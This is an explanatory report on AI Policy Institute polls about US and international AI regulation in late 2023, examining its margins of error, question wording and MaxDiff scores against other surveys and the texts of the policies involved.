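# AI Policy Institute polls on AI regulation, October to December 2023

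## The AI Policy Institute and how it polled

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is a US think tank that polls Americans about artificial intelligence and argues for regulating its most extreme risks. Daniel Colson, who had co-founded the financial technology company Reserve, set it up in 2023. AI policy moved quickly in the last three months of that year. On October 30, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. In November, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired chief executive Sam Altman, who returned within days. In December, the European Union reached a deal on its AI Act. AIPI polled on all three events and on a California bill, and published the answers with calls for lawmakers to act.

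Robertson (2023), in the Politico newsletter *What people actually think about AI*, dates the founding of the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) to May 2023 and its public launch to August. In its launch release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, AIPI promised Washington "a common, nonpartisan set of resources" on AI. It wrote that the field lacked an organization "to both gauge and shape public opinion on the issues", a role it meant to fill. It said its mission was to "channel how Americans feel about artificial intelligence and pressure lawmakers to take action".

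These aims are compatible, since a group can favor neither party and still want a particular result. AIPI was open about the result it wanted. It argued that most voters supported a slowdown, which gave politicians an incentive to support one too, and that polling would establish AIPI with lawmakers as an expert on the subject. It conceded one weakness in the plan, which was that AI was "currently less salient as a political issue than other topics". Reporters noticed the advocacy from the start. Axios' *Exclusive poll*, which carried the first results, described AIPI as favoring a cautious approach, and Schreckinger (2023), in *AI vs. public opinion*, another Politico newsletter, wrote that it was founded to push the government to check AI companies' grandest ambitions. On its website, AIPI now calls itself an "independent research organization" and notes that Colson separately runs the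 AI Policy Network, a lobbying non-profit.

An advocacy group's poll can be accurate, but the group picks the topics, writes the questions and decides which results go at the top of the press release. The exact wording of the questions therefore matters more here than it would with a pollster that has no stake in the answers.

### The baseline: July and September 2023

AIPI commissioned its first two polls from YouGov, which surveys people online. The first ran from July 18 to 21 among 1,001 voters, with a margin of error of ±3.3 points. It found that 72% of voters preferred to slow down AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up, while 62% were mainly concerned about AI and 21% were mainly excited. Axios reported that 56% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI and 14% did not. In a second release from the same survey, AIPI reported that 65% supported making developers show that advanced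 models are safe before release, and 11% opposed it. About half of voters supported a legally mandated pause on AI research, and a quarter opposed it.

YouGov ran the second poll from September 2 to 6 among 1,118 voters, with a margin of error of ±3.2 percentage points. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reported that 47% opposed and 23% supported open sourcing powerful models, which means publishing them for anyone to run or modify. When asked to weigh risks against benefits, 71% chose caution and 29% worried that too much caution would forfeit the benefits. Another release from the same poll, *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, reported that 73% supported holding AI companies liable for harm from their technology and 11% opposed it.

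AIPI had already found large majorities in favor of caution before the executive order or the turmoil at OpenAI, so a similar majority in November is not evidence that November's news changed anyone's mind. The two YouGov polls also gave mixed results. In July, 82% of voters did not trust tech executives to regulate AI. In September, however, 68% thought that companies calling for strict safety controls were trying to do what was best for the public, while 31% attributed the calls to self-interest.

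AIPI also reported some of its own figures inconsistently. The headline of its launch release gives the share of voters who believe AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83%, but the list of findings below it gives 86%. In November 2026, AIPI's home page still showed the July results, but with 82% in favor of slowing down AI instead of the original release's 72%. The share in favor of speeding up is 8% in both, so the 82% looks like a copying error.

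### Five polls in the autumn

| Field date (2023) | Population | Sample | Margin of error | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 25–26 | People in California | 1,105 | ±4.4 | State AI safety bill SB 294, company liability, policy priorities |
| Not stated; the order dates from October 30 | Registered US voters | 1,132 | ±3.8 | Biden's executive order |
| November 20–21 | Americans | Nearly 1,300 | ±4.3 | AI-generated content, superhuman AI, AI in war, international agreements |
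| November 29–30 | Registered US voters | 1,238 | ±3.9 | OpenAI's leadership crisis, liability, lethal drones, effective accelerationism |
| December 13 | "U.S. adults" and "voters" in the same release | 1,222 | ±4.2 | EU AI Act, AI and virus research, AI-written articles |

AIPI ran the California poll with Encode Justice, a youth movement that campaigns for AI regulation. Their joint release, *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage*, calls it AIPI's fourth poll, but counting by rounds of interviews, it was the third. The counts differ because AIPI had labeled its second September release its "third set of data", although it drew on the same interviews as the release six days earlier.

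AIPI's next known poll after the executive order poll ran on November 20–21. The interviews took place in the last days of the OpenAI crisis, though the results that Robertson reported concern AI in general. The poll is easy to overlook because AIPI gave it first to Politico, a day before the planned release on November 30. By then the next survey, on OpenAI, was already under way.

The polls also differ in the populations they describe. Registered voters are a narrower group than adults, and the AI Policy Institute's *Poll* release on the EU law uses both terms for the same 1,222 people. Anyone comparing these polls has to allow for that, as well as for changes in the questions.

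### Panels and weights

For the autumn polls, AIPI stopped using YouGov and ran the surveys itself. It recruited respondents from web panels through Lucid, an online marketplace where researchers buy survey answers, according to its release on the executive order, *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations Support President Biden's...* These panels are opt-in, meaning that their members signed up to take surveys. YouGov's panel is also opt-in. The methods note in George Washington University's *GW Politics Poll 2024 Presidential Election Panel* (2024), a YouGov survey, describes it as a "non-randomly selected pool". To compensate, YouGov interviewed 3,848 people for that survey and kept the 2,750 who best matched a model of the electorate on gender, age, race and education.

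In a probability panel, by contrast, the pollster invites randomly chosen households, so nobody can volunteer. *There Is Bipartisan Concern About the Use of AI* (2023) reports an AI poll from the same weeks, for which AP-NORC interviewed 1,017 adults on such a panel from October 19 to 23.

Any panel includes too many people from some groups and too few from others, so pollsters weight the answers to correct for this. If college graduates make up half the sample but a third of the electorate, each graduate's answer counts for less than one and everyone else's for more. AIPI weighted the executive order poll to the "projected 2024 electorate", a forecast of who would vote a year later, and the California poll to the demographics of the 2020 general election. In later surveys, such as the one in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), AIPI also weighted respondents by whether they had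 passed attention checks, questions that catch people who click through without reading.

### What the margin of error measures

Weighting has a cost, and it can be read off the published margins. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error on a result near 50% is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*), or about 98/√*n* percentage points.

A random sample of 1,132 voters, the number in the executive order poll, would have a margin of error of 98/√1132 = 2.9 points. AIPI reported 3.8 points, so by its own figure the poll was about as precise as a random sample of (98/3.8)² ≈ 665 people, a little over half its size.

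The loss arises because unequal weights make some people count for more than others. Statisticians usually estimate the effective sample as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If half of 100 respondents have a weight of 0.5 and half have a weight of 1.5, the weights add up to 100 and their squares to 125, so the effective sample is 10,000/125 = 80. The ratio of actual to effective sample, here 1.25, is the design effect, which some pollsters publish. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports 1,320 adults, a design effect of 1.67 and a margin of ±3.48. These figures are consistent, since 98/√1320 is about 2.7 and multiplying that by √1.67 gives about 3.5.

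AIPI's other autumn polls lost more of their effective sample size to weighting. The November 29–30 poll interviewed 1,238 people, but its margin of 3.9 points is what a simple random sample of about 631 would give. The equivalent figures are 544 of 1,222 for December 13, 496 of 1,105 for California, and about 519 of nearly 1,300 for November 20–21. The two YouGov polls kept most of theirs, about 882 of 1,001 in July and 938 of 1,118 in September. One likely reason is that YouGov discards interviews that match the electorate badly before it weights, and the margin doesn't reflect that loss. AIPI's samples probably also started out further from the electorate.

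A wide margin of error does not prove that a sample is poor, however. AP-NORC's probability poll had a margin of ±4.1, equivalent to a random sample of about 571 and similar to AIPI's ±3.8. But the formula for the margin assumes that respondents were chosen at random, whereas people on opt-in panels choose to take part. Some pollsters decline to print a margin for that reason. Mainstreet Research (2024), reporting a US survey that drew partly on an online panel, stated that "a margin of error cannot be assigned". AIPI's margin is better read as an estimate of how much the answers would vary if it drew again from the same panels with the same weights. If people who join survey panels think differently about AI from people of the same age, education and vote who do not, interviewing more panel members would not remove the error.

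Even as a measure of chance, the headline margin applies only to a single percentage for the whole sample. If a third of the effective 665 voters were Republicans, about 222 people, the margin for Republicans alone would be 6.6 points. Robertson reported much of the November 20–21 poll as "net support", the share in favor minus the share against, and the margin for that can be up to twice the headline figure. Most of AIPI's leads, such as 72% to 8%, are far too big to be due to chance, even with these wider margins. The remaining doubt is about the panel and the questions, and problems with the questions have nothing to do with sampling. As Fox News (2024) says in the notes to one of its own polls, "question wording and order can influence results".

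### How the questions worked

AIPI's releases link to two documents: the toplines, which contain the questions and overall results, and the crosstabs, which split those results by party, age and other groups. The releases summarize both, sometimes heavily. The California release says that preventing catastrophic outcomes from AI is "a top priority for 71%" of Californians. That number comes from a MaxDiff exercise, in which AIPI showed respondents random pairs of policy goals and asked which they preferred. The goal won 71% of its pairings, while an average goal would win 50%, since every pairing has one winner. The result shows that people rank this goal above the others on the list, but not how many would call it a top priority if asked directly.

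Informed questions describe a subject before asking about it. The AI Policy Institute's *New Poll* release on OpenAI reports what voters thought of effective accelerationism, a movement for developing AI as fast as possible, after reading a description of it. The December poll did the same with the EU's AI Act. This method lets pollsters ask about things most people have never heard of, but the answers are reactions to the description and may not resemble any opinion respondents held beforehand.

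Much then depends on how the description is worded. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, a later set of toplines, includes questions that give arguments on both sides. Its question on open-source AI first gives the supporters' argument that openness spreads the benefits beyond a few entities, and then the opponents' more alarming argument that bad actors could use the models to build biological weapons. Given both arguments, 56% of respondents said no to open sourcing powerful models, 15% said yes and 29% did not know. In September AIPI also simplified its open-source question by leaving out any mention of model "weights", the learned numbers that a developer publishes. It expected few respondents to know the term, and acknowledged that the omission made the question slightly less precise.

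A forced choice makes respondents pick between two positions, without a "don't know" option. Readers can recognize one in a press release by two percentages that add up to about 100, like September's 71% and 29% on caution. The option matters because Robertson found that in the November 20–21 poll, 15% to 20% of respondents chose it on almost every question that offered it.

The same later toplines show how much a question's format can affect the result. When asked whether AI progress should be going faster or slower, with no third option, 83% of respondents chose slower. A few questions earlier, the same people were asked whether they agreed that it would be a good thing if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", with "not sure" as an option. Half agreed, 33% disagreed and 17% were unsure. That statement went further than the faster-or-slower question, so some of the 33-point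 gap reflects a real difference between people's views on slowing AI a little and slowing it a lot. The poll's margin of error was 4.9 points.

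## The executive order and the Bletchley Park summit

Executive Order 14110 was 36 pages long and covered subjects ranging from visas for AI researchers to the sale of synthetic DNA. Its main requirement for AI companies was to tell the government what they were building.

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as designing biological weapons or evading human control, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected training from attack, who held the model's weights, and how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately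 look for flaws and dangerous behavior. Until the government wrote guidance on these tests, companies had to report the results of any they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real events and self-replication.

The order set a provisional threshold for these duties at 10²⁶ computing operations in training, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second had to report them too. At its theoretical maximum speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold in 10²⁶/10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days.

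These rules gave the government information, but no power to stop a training run or a release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the whole order and concluded in *On the Executive Order* that it "mostly demands a lot of reports", nearly all of them from within the government. In a companion post, *Reactions to the Executive Order*, he called the reporting duties on companies "very mild".

### AIPI's poll of registered voters

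The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled 1,132 registered voters and found that 69% supported the executive order and 15% opposed it. Support was 64% among Republicans and 65% among independents. AIPI's release gives no figure for Democrats, but if the three groups were equal in size, it would be about 78%. On regulation in general, 75% of voters thought the government should do more, 18% thought it had done enough and 6% thought it had done too much.

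*Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list by the research group AI Impacts, dates the poll to October 2023. If that is right, respondents had at most two days to hear about the order, so the 69% is best read as approval of AIPI's description of it. The release does not quote that description, but it paraphrases several other questions and lists the provisions voters liked best, and both can be compared with the order's text.

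| AIPI's question or description | Result | What the order did |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and monitoring of large training runs should be stronger, or such rules unduly restrict companies | 71% to 10% | Made developers report training plans, security measures and test results |
| Focus on restricting potentially dangerous capabilities, or on wider access and lower prices for consumers | 71% to 15% | Set no limit on what a model could be capable of |
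| Companies without federal funding should have to order from labs that screen for dangerous biological material | 61% to 12% | Applied the rule only to federally funded research |
| Disclosure of AI use | Among the most popular provisions | Ordered reports and guidance on labeling, including for the government's own content |
| Preventing companies from training powerful models "without Americans' knowledge" | Among the most popular provisions | Required reports to the government |

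AIPI's polling differed most from the executive order on biological synthesis. Some laboratories make DNA to order, and screening means checking that a customer is not buying part of a dangerous pathogen. The order required agencies that fund life-sciences research to make their grantees buy from suppliers that screen. AIPI asked about companies that receive no federal money, which this rule did not cover, so the 61% measures support for going further than Biden did. The order's own rule might well have polled higher, since it only attached a condition to public money.

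The question on training runs combined the opinion that testing and monitoring are important with the opinion that the rules should be stronger. A voter who thought the new rules were important and about right would have had trouble answering, and AIPI reports no figure for that view. The 71% shows that few voters feared overregulation, but it is weaker evidence that they had considered the order's requirements and found them too weak.

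AIPI's phrase "without Americans' knowledge" is misleading because it suggests that the public would find out. Companies had to inform the Department of Commerce, and the reporting section did not provide for publishing what they sent. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, told its newsletter readers that companies "must disclose large training runs", which is accurate if readers understand that the disclosure is to the government. If the questionnaire used language similar to AIPI's, some voters were approving a right to know that the order did not give them.

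### What other pollsters found

Independent polls nevertheless support AIPI's general result. AI Impacts lists an August 2023 YouGov survey of 1,000 people in which 52% wanted AI to be much more regulated and 26% somewhat more. The 78% total is close to AIPI's 75%, although YouGov ran its survey two months before the order.

Ipsos, a commercial pollster, asked about individual parts of the order in November. *There's strong bipartisan support for Biden's executive order on AI* reports that more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans supported each of four measures: developing standards to test that AI systems are safe, setting best practices for detecting AI-made content, issuing guidance to keep AI from discriminating in housing and other federal programs, and working with other countries. Ipsos' descriptions are much closer to the order's text than AIPI's are, and Republican support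 for each measure was still higher than the 64% AIPI found for the order as a whole. Republicans may have liked the individual measures more than a package with Biden's name on it.

Ipsos found the parties furthest apart on the part of the agenda that would increase federal funding for AI research, which 60% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans supported. AIPI's release reports agreement between the parties but does not cover research funding.

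Labeling was popular across polls. A random-sample AP-NORC poll that finished a week before Biden signed the order found that 65% favored having technology companies label AI-generated content on their platforms. In a Morning Consult poll for Axios, 78% wanted political advertisements to disclose their use of AI.

That poll is also the best evidence on how much people cared. Morning Consult interviewed 2,203 adults online from October 27 to 29, ending the day before the signing. Regulating AI ranked 11th out of 15 priorities, with 27% calling it a top priority and another 33% calling it important but a lower priority. Preventing a government shutdown ranked first. A person can want more regulation without ranking it above health care or the economy, so AIPI's 75% and Morning Consult's 27% are compatible. The 27% is more useful to a member of Congress deciding what to spend time on.

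Morning Consult also asked who would be best placed to regulate AI. The consultancy Seven Letter's *Artificial Intelligence Public Polling* (2024), a set of slides, reproduces the answers:

| Best entity to regulate AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| None: AI cannot be regulated effectively | 34% |
| A new Department of AI | 26% |
| Private sector | 16% |
| Congress | 12% |
| Global organizations | 7% |
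| The White House | 5% |

Axios reported that 44% of women and 23% of men thought regulating AI was not possible, an average of about 34%, which agrees with the slides. The 5% figure for the White House is compatible with 69% support for a White House order, because respondents could pick only one answer and the choices included a new federal department. Syracuse University's *Experts Say Federal Agency or Global Organization Should Govern AI* reports a survey with similar choices, in which 4% of computer science professors at leading US universities chose the White House and 37% preferred a Department of AI.

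The 34% is harder to explain away, because other surveys on AI Impacts' list found the same doubt. In an April 2023 Fox News phone poll of 1,004 registered voters, 76% called federal regulation of AI very or somewhat important, but 59% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to do it properly. AIPI's release on the executive order covers only what people wanted from government, not whether they expected it to work.

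A later AIPI survey shows how much the answer options matter, even on a simple question. In January 2024, AIPI asked 1,022 voters whether the government should do more or less to regulate AI, with no middle option. According to Seven Letter's slides, 77% said more and 23% said less. In the executive order poll, which also offered "enough", 75% chose more and 6% chose too much. The samples and wording differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that AIPI's three-quarters majority for more regulation was solid and that many people in the middle leaned against further rules.

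### The Bletchley Park summit

Two days after Biden signed the order, the British government opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking center. About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended on November 1 and 2. The summit's first result was the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. According to UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 governments signed it, and a UK government (2023) press release names the United States and China among them.

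The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participating companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and that governments committed to developing their own capacity for such tests, "depending on their circumstances". Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do this work. The countries also backed a report on the state of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. South Korea and France agreed to host further summits.

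None of this was binding on companies. Several participants said voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis, and some suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before deploying it. The summit put off discussion of both ideas. In July, AIPI had found that 65% of US voters supported the second idea.

AIPI does not appear to have asked Americans about the summit itself. Its closest earlier poll was the July survey described in its *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes*. According to AI Impacts, 41% of voters in that survey preferred international regulation of AI and 24% preferred national regulation, after reading brief arguments. PoliticsHome's *Public Supports AI Safety Summit* reports a Savanta poll of 2,060 people in the UK, of whom 76% thought it important for their country to host the summit.

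The best source on American opinion about the summit's subject is a survey that the British government commissioned from the pollster Deltapoll. Deltapoll interviewed adults online in nine countries, including 1,126 in the United States, from October 9 to 13. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the government body in charge, summarized the results in *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, which mostly reports ranges across countries. Agreement that independent experts should test powerful AI ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in the UK and Singapore, so the American figure lies somewhere in between. Support for a government-backed institute to do the testing ranged from 51% to 65%. The United States was one of six countries where the largest group of respondents thought AI had more risks than benefits.

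Deltapoll found less US agreement than AIPI had on a similar question. It asked whether "mitigating the risk of extinction should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, adapting a statement that many AI scientists and executives had signed that May. Agreement was highest in South Korea, at 56%, so US agreement was at most 56%. When AIPI put almost the same sentence to US voters in July, 70% agreed. Two other US surveys on AI Impacts' list, both from June 2023, found 55% and 59%.

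AIPI's figure is at least 11 points above the others, a gap too wide to be chance. The choice of panel is unlikely to explain this, since YouGov conducted both AIPI's survey and the one that found 55%. AIPI interviewed voters, not all adults, and the answer options may have differed. AIPI's questionnaire also covered many other dangers of AI, and if those questions came first, they could have made people more likely to agree. All four surveys found far more agreement than disagreement, so AIPI was right about which side was larger, but it probably overstated the majority.

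### Repeal

By the summer of 2024, Donald Trump was running for president again and wanted to repeal Biden's order. In July, AIPI asked nearly 1,000 people about repealing it. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson, 2024) reported that 43% of Republicans favored repeal, 20 points higher than the share of Democrats.

In AIPI's 2023 poll, 64% of Republicans had supported the order, so at most 36% could have wanted it repealed. A rise from 36% to 43% could be chance in party subgroups of a few hundred people, or it could reflect nine months of Trump targeting the order. Repeal did not have majority support even among Republicans.

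The same survey offered three approaches to AI for a second Trump term, without tying them to Biden's order. Only 3% of Trump voters wanted to remove all regulations on AI, while 31% wanted rules as strict as possible and 44% wanted to remove barriers but add safety rules. Biden voters answered similarly, with 5%, 30% and 35%. Many of the Republicans who favored repeal must therefore have wanted some AI regulation other than Biden's.

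Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. He did so through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, which canceled a long list of orders, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an online copy of the US Code. A second order, which the Federal Register (2025) printed on January 31, required officials to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order. Republicans continued to support federal checks on advanced models. In an AIPI survey that the Star-Telegram reported in June 2026, 64% of them backed a formal government review before release.

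## The OpenAI board crisis and rules for frontier models

On November 17, 2023, eighteen days after Biden signed his order, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Unusually, the board of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's for-profit business and was responsible for making sure that artificial general intelligence benefited humanity. The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27*, news reports later described him as playing board members against each other to try to remove one of them, Helen Toner. She had co-written a paper that criticized the release of ChatGPT and praised OpenAI's rival Anthropic for delaying a model.

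Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. On November 21, OpenAI announced that he would return under a new board. Of the directors who had fired him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat.

### What voters made of the crisis

In an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,238 registered voters on November 29 and 30, 59% thought the "leadership chaos" at OpenAI increased the need for government regulation of AI, and 13% thought it reduced the need.

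This question measures whether voters saw the crisis as an argument for regulation, not how much regulation they wanted or whether the crisis changed their minds. People who had favored strict rules for years could also answer that the need had increased. In AIPI's poll on the executive order, 75% of registered voters had said the government should do more to regulate AI. If voters in the two polls held similar views, at least 16% wanted more regulation but did not think the events at OpenAI had increased the need for it.

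Daniel Colson, AIPI's director, said the saga had made it clear to Americans "that we cannot rely on private industry to govern AI". GZERO Media's interview *Like asking the butcher how to test his meat* also covered both the "OpenAI fiasco" and the need for regulation. But it was not obvious which regulation would have helped. Phil Siegel, founder of a disaster-preparedness non-profit, said in Fox News' *Congress AI concerns would make Orwell blush, after Sam Altman's testimony* that he hoped investors would demand a larger and more professional board, and added, "Not sure you can regulate that".

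Commentators also disagreed about whether the dispute had been about the dangers of AI. In *AI #43*, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Marietje Schaake that called the crisis a clash over the effect of OpenAI's product on society, and evidence that companies' internal safeguards were fragile. He replied that this "was very much not what happened" and that writers had assumed, without checking the facts, that the dispute must have been about safety.

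If Siegel and Mowshowitz are right, the crisis was a failure of corporate governance, and the rules AIPI usually polls on, such as safety tests and liability for harm, would not have prevented it. The 59% may still have been reacting sensibly, since voters who watched a leading AI company nearly collapse in five days could reasonably have concluded that it needed outside oversight. But the figure is weak evidence for any particular rule.

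The AI Policy Institute's November release does not report what voters thought of OpenAI itself. The institute asked about that in a later poll, after OpenAI had demonstrated its GPT-4o model and the company's safety team had broken up. In that poll, 52% of Americans had an unfavorable opinion of OpenAI, while 54% had a favorable opinion of Microsoft and 61% of Google. By then OpenAI had given people several reasons to dislike it, so the 52% cannot be attributed to the board crisis alone.

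In AIPI's November poll, 74% of voters opposed letting automated drones decide on their own whether to kill people, and 10% were in favor. AIPI presented this as opposition to recent moves by the Pentagon. More than two years later, during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, Morning Consult (2026) independently surveyed 1,976 adults and found that 79% wanted a person to make the final decision on any use of lethal force. The share was 81% among both Democrats and Republicans. Because two pollsters got similar results with different wording and in different years, this is one of AIPI's best-supported findings.

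### The question on effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", a movement for faster AI development, drew much press attention in late 2023. Few voters could have had an opinion of it, so AIPI first described its followers as wanting to "do everything possible to speed up AI technology" because they expect it to do more good than harm. After reading the description, 65% of voters viewed the group unfavorably and 13% favorably.

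AIPI's summary is a fair short account of the movement's central belief. A New York Times article reprinted as DT Next's *The Automation Race* called e/acc's approach "all-gas, no-brakes" and said its adherents believe that AI's benefits far outweigh its harms. But the summary leaves out reasons for this belief that appear in both that article and The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Effective accelerationists favor open-source AI over control by big corporations. They argue that people will learn to handle a new technology only by building it, and they see themselves as a counterweight to a public mood that has turned against technology in general.

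Including these reasons could have moved the result in either direction. In AIPI's September poll, 47% of voters opposed open-sourcing powerful models and 23% favored it. But opposition to corporate control might have appealed to the large majority who did not trust tech executives to regulate AI.

The description also omitted intermediate positions. That November, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published an essay proposing what he called "d/acc" (the "d" stands for defense, among other things). As the Center for AI Safety summarized it, Buterin wanted to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and better cybersecurity, while treating AI as a possible threat to humanity's existence. A voter who agreed with him would probably have disliked a group that wanted to do "everything possible" to speed up AI, and would have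 been counted in the 65%.

The result is similar to AIPI's July finding that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. This is expected, because the description of the movement was almost entirely about speed. The 65% is therefore best read as a second measurement of how voters felt about faster AI. It is poor evidence about the movement's reputation, since most respondents had probably just learned that it existed.

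AIPI seems to have also asked about other groups. Mowshowitz's *AI #42* discusses what appears to be the same poll and mentions "some groups people do and do not like, and a new champion of unpopularity". Of these groups, AIPI's press release included only the accelerationists. Mowshowitz also noted that answers to the poll's other questions differed only slightly by party, sex and education, and found it remarkable that AI remained "completely unpolarized".

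### California and SB 294

A month before the OpenAI poll, on October 25 and 26, AIPI and Encode Justice polled 1,105 people in California about SB 294, the Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act. This state bill on the responsible development of AI models was a forerunner of the better-known SB 1047 of 2024. AIPI announced that the vast majority of Californians supported "multiple provisions" of the bill, but it did not list a result for the bill as a whole. The poll therefore shows support for some of the ideas in SB 294, but not how people would have judged the complete bill, with its costs and enforcement.

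Testing was the most popular of these ideas. AIPI found that 74% of Californians thought AI companies should have to test and certify powerful models, and 7% thought they should not. Support was 76% among both Democrats and Republicans, and 68% among independents. A smaller majority, 63%, supported liability for harm, and 14% opposed it.

AIPI's polling suggests that Californians were no friendlier to the AI industry than other Americans, although they live closest to it and gain the most from its jobs and taxes. In California, 63% were concerned about the growth of AI and 22% were excited, almost the same as the 62% and 21% that AIPI had found among voters nationally in July. Trust in tech executives is harder to compare. In California, 60% said that executives could not be trusted to regulate themselves, 12% said they could, and 28% gave neither answer. Nationally, 82% had expressed distrust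 in July. The 22-point gap is too large to be chance, but a difference in the answer options could account for much of it.

AIPI also made respondents choose between two statements about the state's role:

- California should be a leader in setting rules for AI, because it is a leader in technology (68%).
- Regulation would destroy jobs and drive tech companies out of the state, so California should lean toward staying business-friendly (32%).

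Each statement combines a policy with a reason for it, so neither fits someone who wants strict rules because AI is dangerous, or someone who opposes state rules because Congress should write them. The first statement appeals to state pride and mentions no downside. The second states as fact the argument that opponents of AI regulation in California use most, that regulation would destroy jobs. That makes the 68% more convincing than a majority for testing in a question that mentions no drawbacks. About a third of Californians sided with the economic argument when they saw it, far more than the 7% who had opposed testing.

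### Why 71% on catastrophe is not 71% of people

The California poll included a MaxDiff exercise, in which respondents chose between random pairs of policy goals. They chose preventing AI catastrophes such as bioterrorism and cyberattacks in 71% of the pairs that included it, preventing human extinction in 61%, and requiring safety audits before release in 60%. These percentages don't measure the share of Californians who support each goal.

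Suppose everybody prefers goal A to goal B and goal B to goal C. If each pairing comes up equally often, A wins every time and scores 100%, B beats C but loses to A and scores 50%, and C scores 0%. The average is 50%, as it would be for any other set of preferences, because every pairing produces one win and one loss. The scores would also be the same whether respondents thought all three goals were urgent or all three were a waste of money, because they would have to pick one goal from each pair either way.

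The average score depends on how many goals respondents see at once. Many MaxDiff surveys show four or five and ask for the best and the worst. With four, the average goal is chosen as best 25% of the time, so a score of 50% would be excellent. The California poll showed two, which makes 50% the average, and the 60% for safety audits is moderately above it.

The scores do contain information about rank. Preventing catastrophe wins 71% of the time, which gives it odds of about 2.4 to 1 against a typical rival. Preventing extinction wins 61% of the time, for odds of about 1.6 to 1. The usual statistical model for paired choices estimates a contest between two goals by dividing one set of odds by the other. The result here is about 1.6 to 1 in favor of preventing catastrophe, so the model estimates that about 61% of Californians would choose it over preventing extinction if they saw the two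 together.

Respondents may have ranked extinction lower, though it would be the worst catastrophe, because they thought terrorism and cyberattacks more likely or found them easier to picture. The ranking also depends on what else was on the list. If AIPI had included lower rents or better schools, the goals related to AI would have had much stiffer competition, and a 71% for preventing catastrophe would have been some evidence of its importance to voters in general.

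### The December poll and the EU's AI Act

On December 8, European Union institutions reached a provisional agreement on the AI Act, the first broad law on AI in a major Western economy. It sorts uses of AI into tiers by risk. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #29*, the agreement regulated high-risk uses, such as hiring and pricing credit, and banned others, such as social credit scoring and predicting which individuals will commit crimes. Some AI startups had lobbied unsuccessfully to keep foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, out of the law. The Center for AI Safety reported that the agreement required developers of all general-purpose systems to assess and reduce risks.

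Five days later, on December 13, the AI Policy Institute polled 1,222 people, whom it described as both adults and voters. After reading about the act's tiers and testing requirements, 48% supported passing it and 13% said the EU should not pass it.

AIPI called the result, 48% in favor and 13% against, "nearly a 4:1 margin". The ratio is accurate (3.7 to 1), but it leaves out the roughly 39% of the sample who did not take a side, three times as many people as opposed the law. A split of 74% to 20% would give the same ratio with only 6% not taking a side. Mowshowitz, who looked through the full results, wrote that the options in favor of regulation had "strong majorities on every question", but support for the AI Act was below half.

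Support was higher for regulation in the United States. AIPI found that 64% thought the country needed similar regulation to impose testing requirements on powerful foundation models, "prioritizing safety over speed". Many Americans may have had a clear opinion about their own country but none about what Europe should do. The questions also differed in scope, since the AI Act is a long law with bans and rules for employers and banks, whereas the American question, as AIPI summarized it, was about testing the most powerful models. The headline that voters support "EU-style" regulation is therefore too broad, because the majority support AIPI found was for one part of it.

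That part was missing from a bill then before the US Senate. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar had proposed that companies assess high-risk AI systems every two years and certify their own compliance with safety guidelines. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that the bill's main provisions would not apply to many general-purpose models, including GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable. The government could block a system only if its developer had intentionally broken the rules. AIPI's 64% suggests that the public wanted what the bill left out, although AIPI did not ask about the bill.

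Sixty-four percent of respondents supported giving the government an emergency capacity to shut down the riskiest AI research "if it is deemed necessary", and 16% opposed it. The question is easy to agree with because the power would apply only to the most dangerous work, and only after somebody had decided that a shutdown was needed. The political argument would start over who decides and on what evidence. People who distrust the government could easily support the power in principle but oppose every agency that might hold it.

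A large part of the December poll was about viruses. Federal officials were revising the guidelines for research on dangerous pathogens, and AIPI asked about that research and about AI's possible role in it:

| Statement or policy | Share in agreement |
|---|---|
| Make scientists who experiment on dangerous viruses follow oversight protocols | 83% |
| Stop funders from paying for experiments that make viruses more dangerous | 81% |
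| Concern that bad actors could use AI to create biological weapons | 68% |
| Test all AI models before release to make sure they cannot be used to create biological weapons | 67% |

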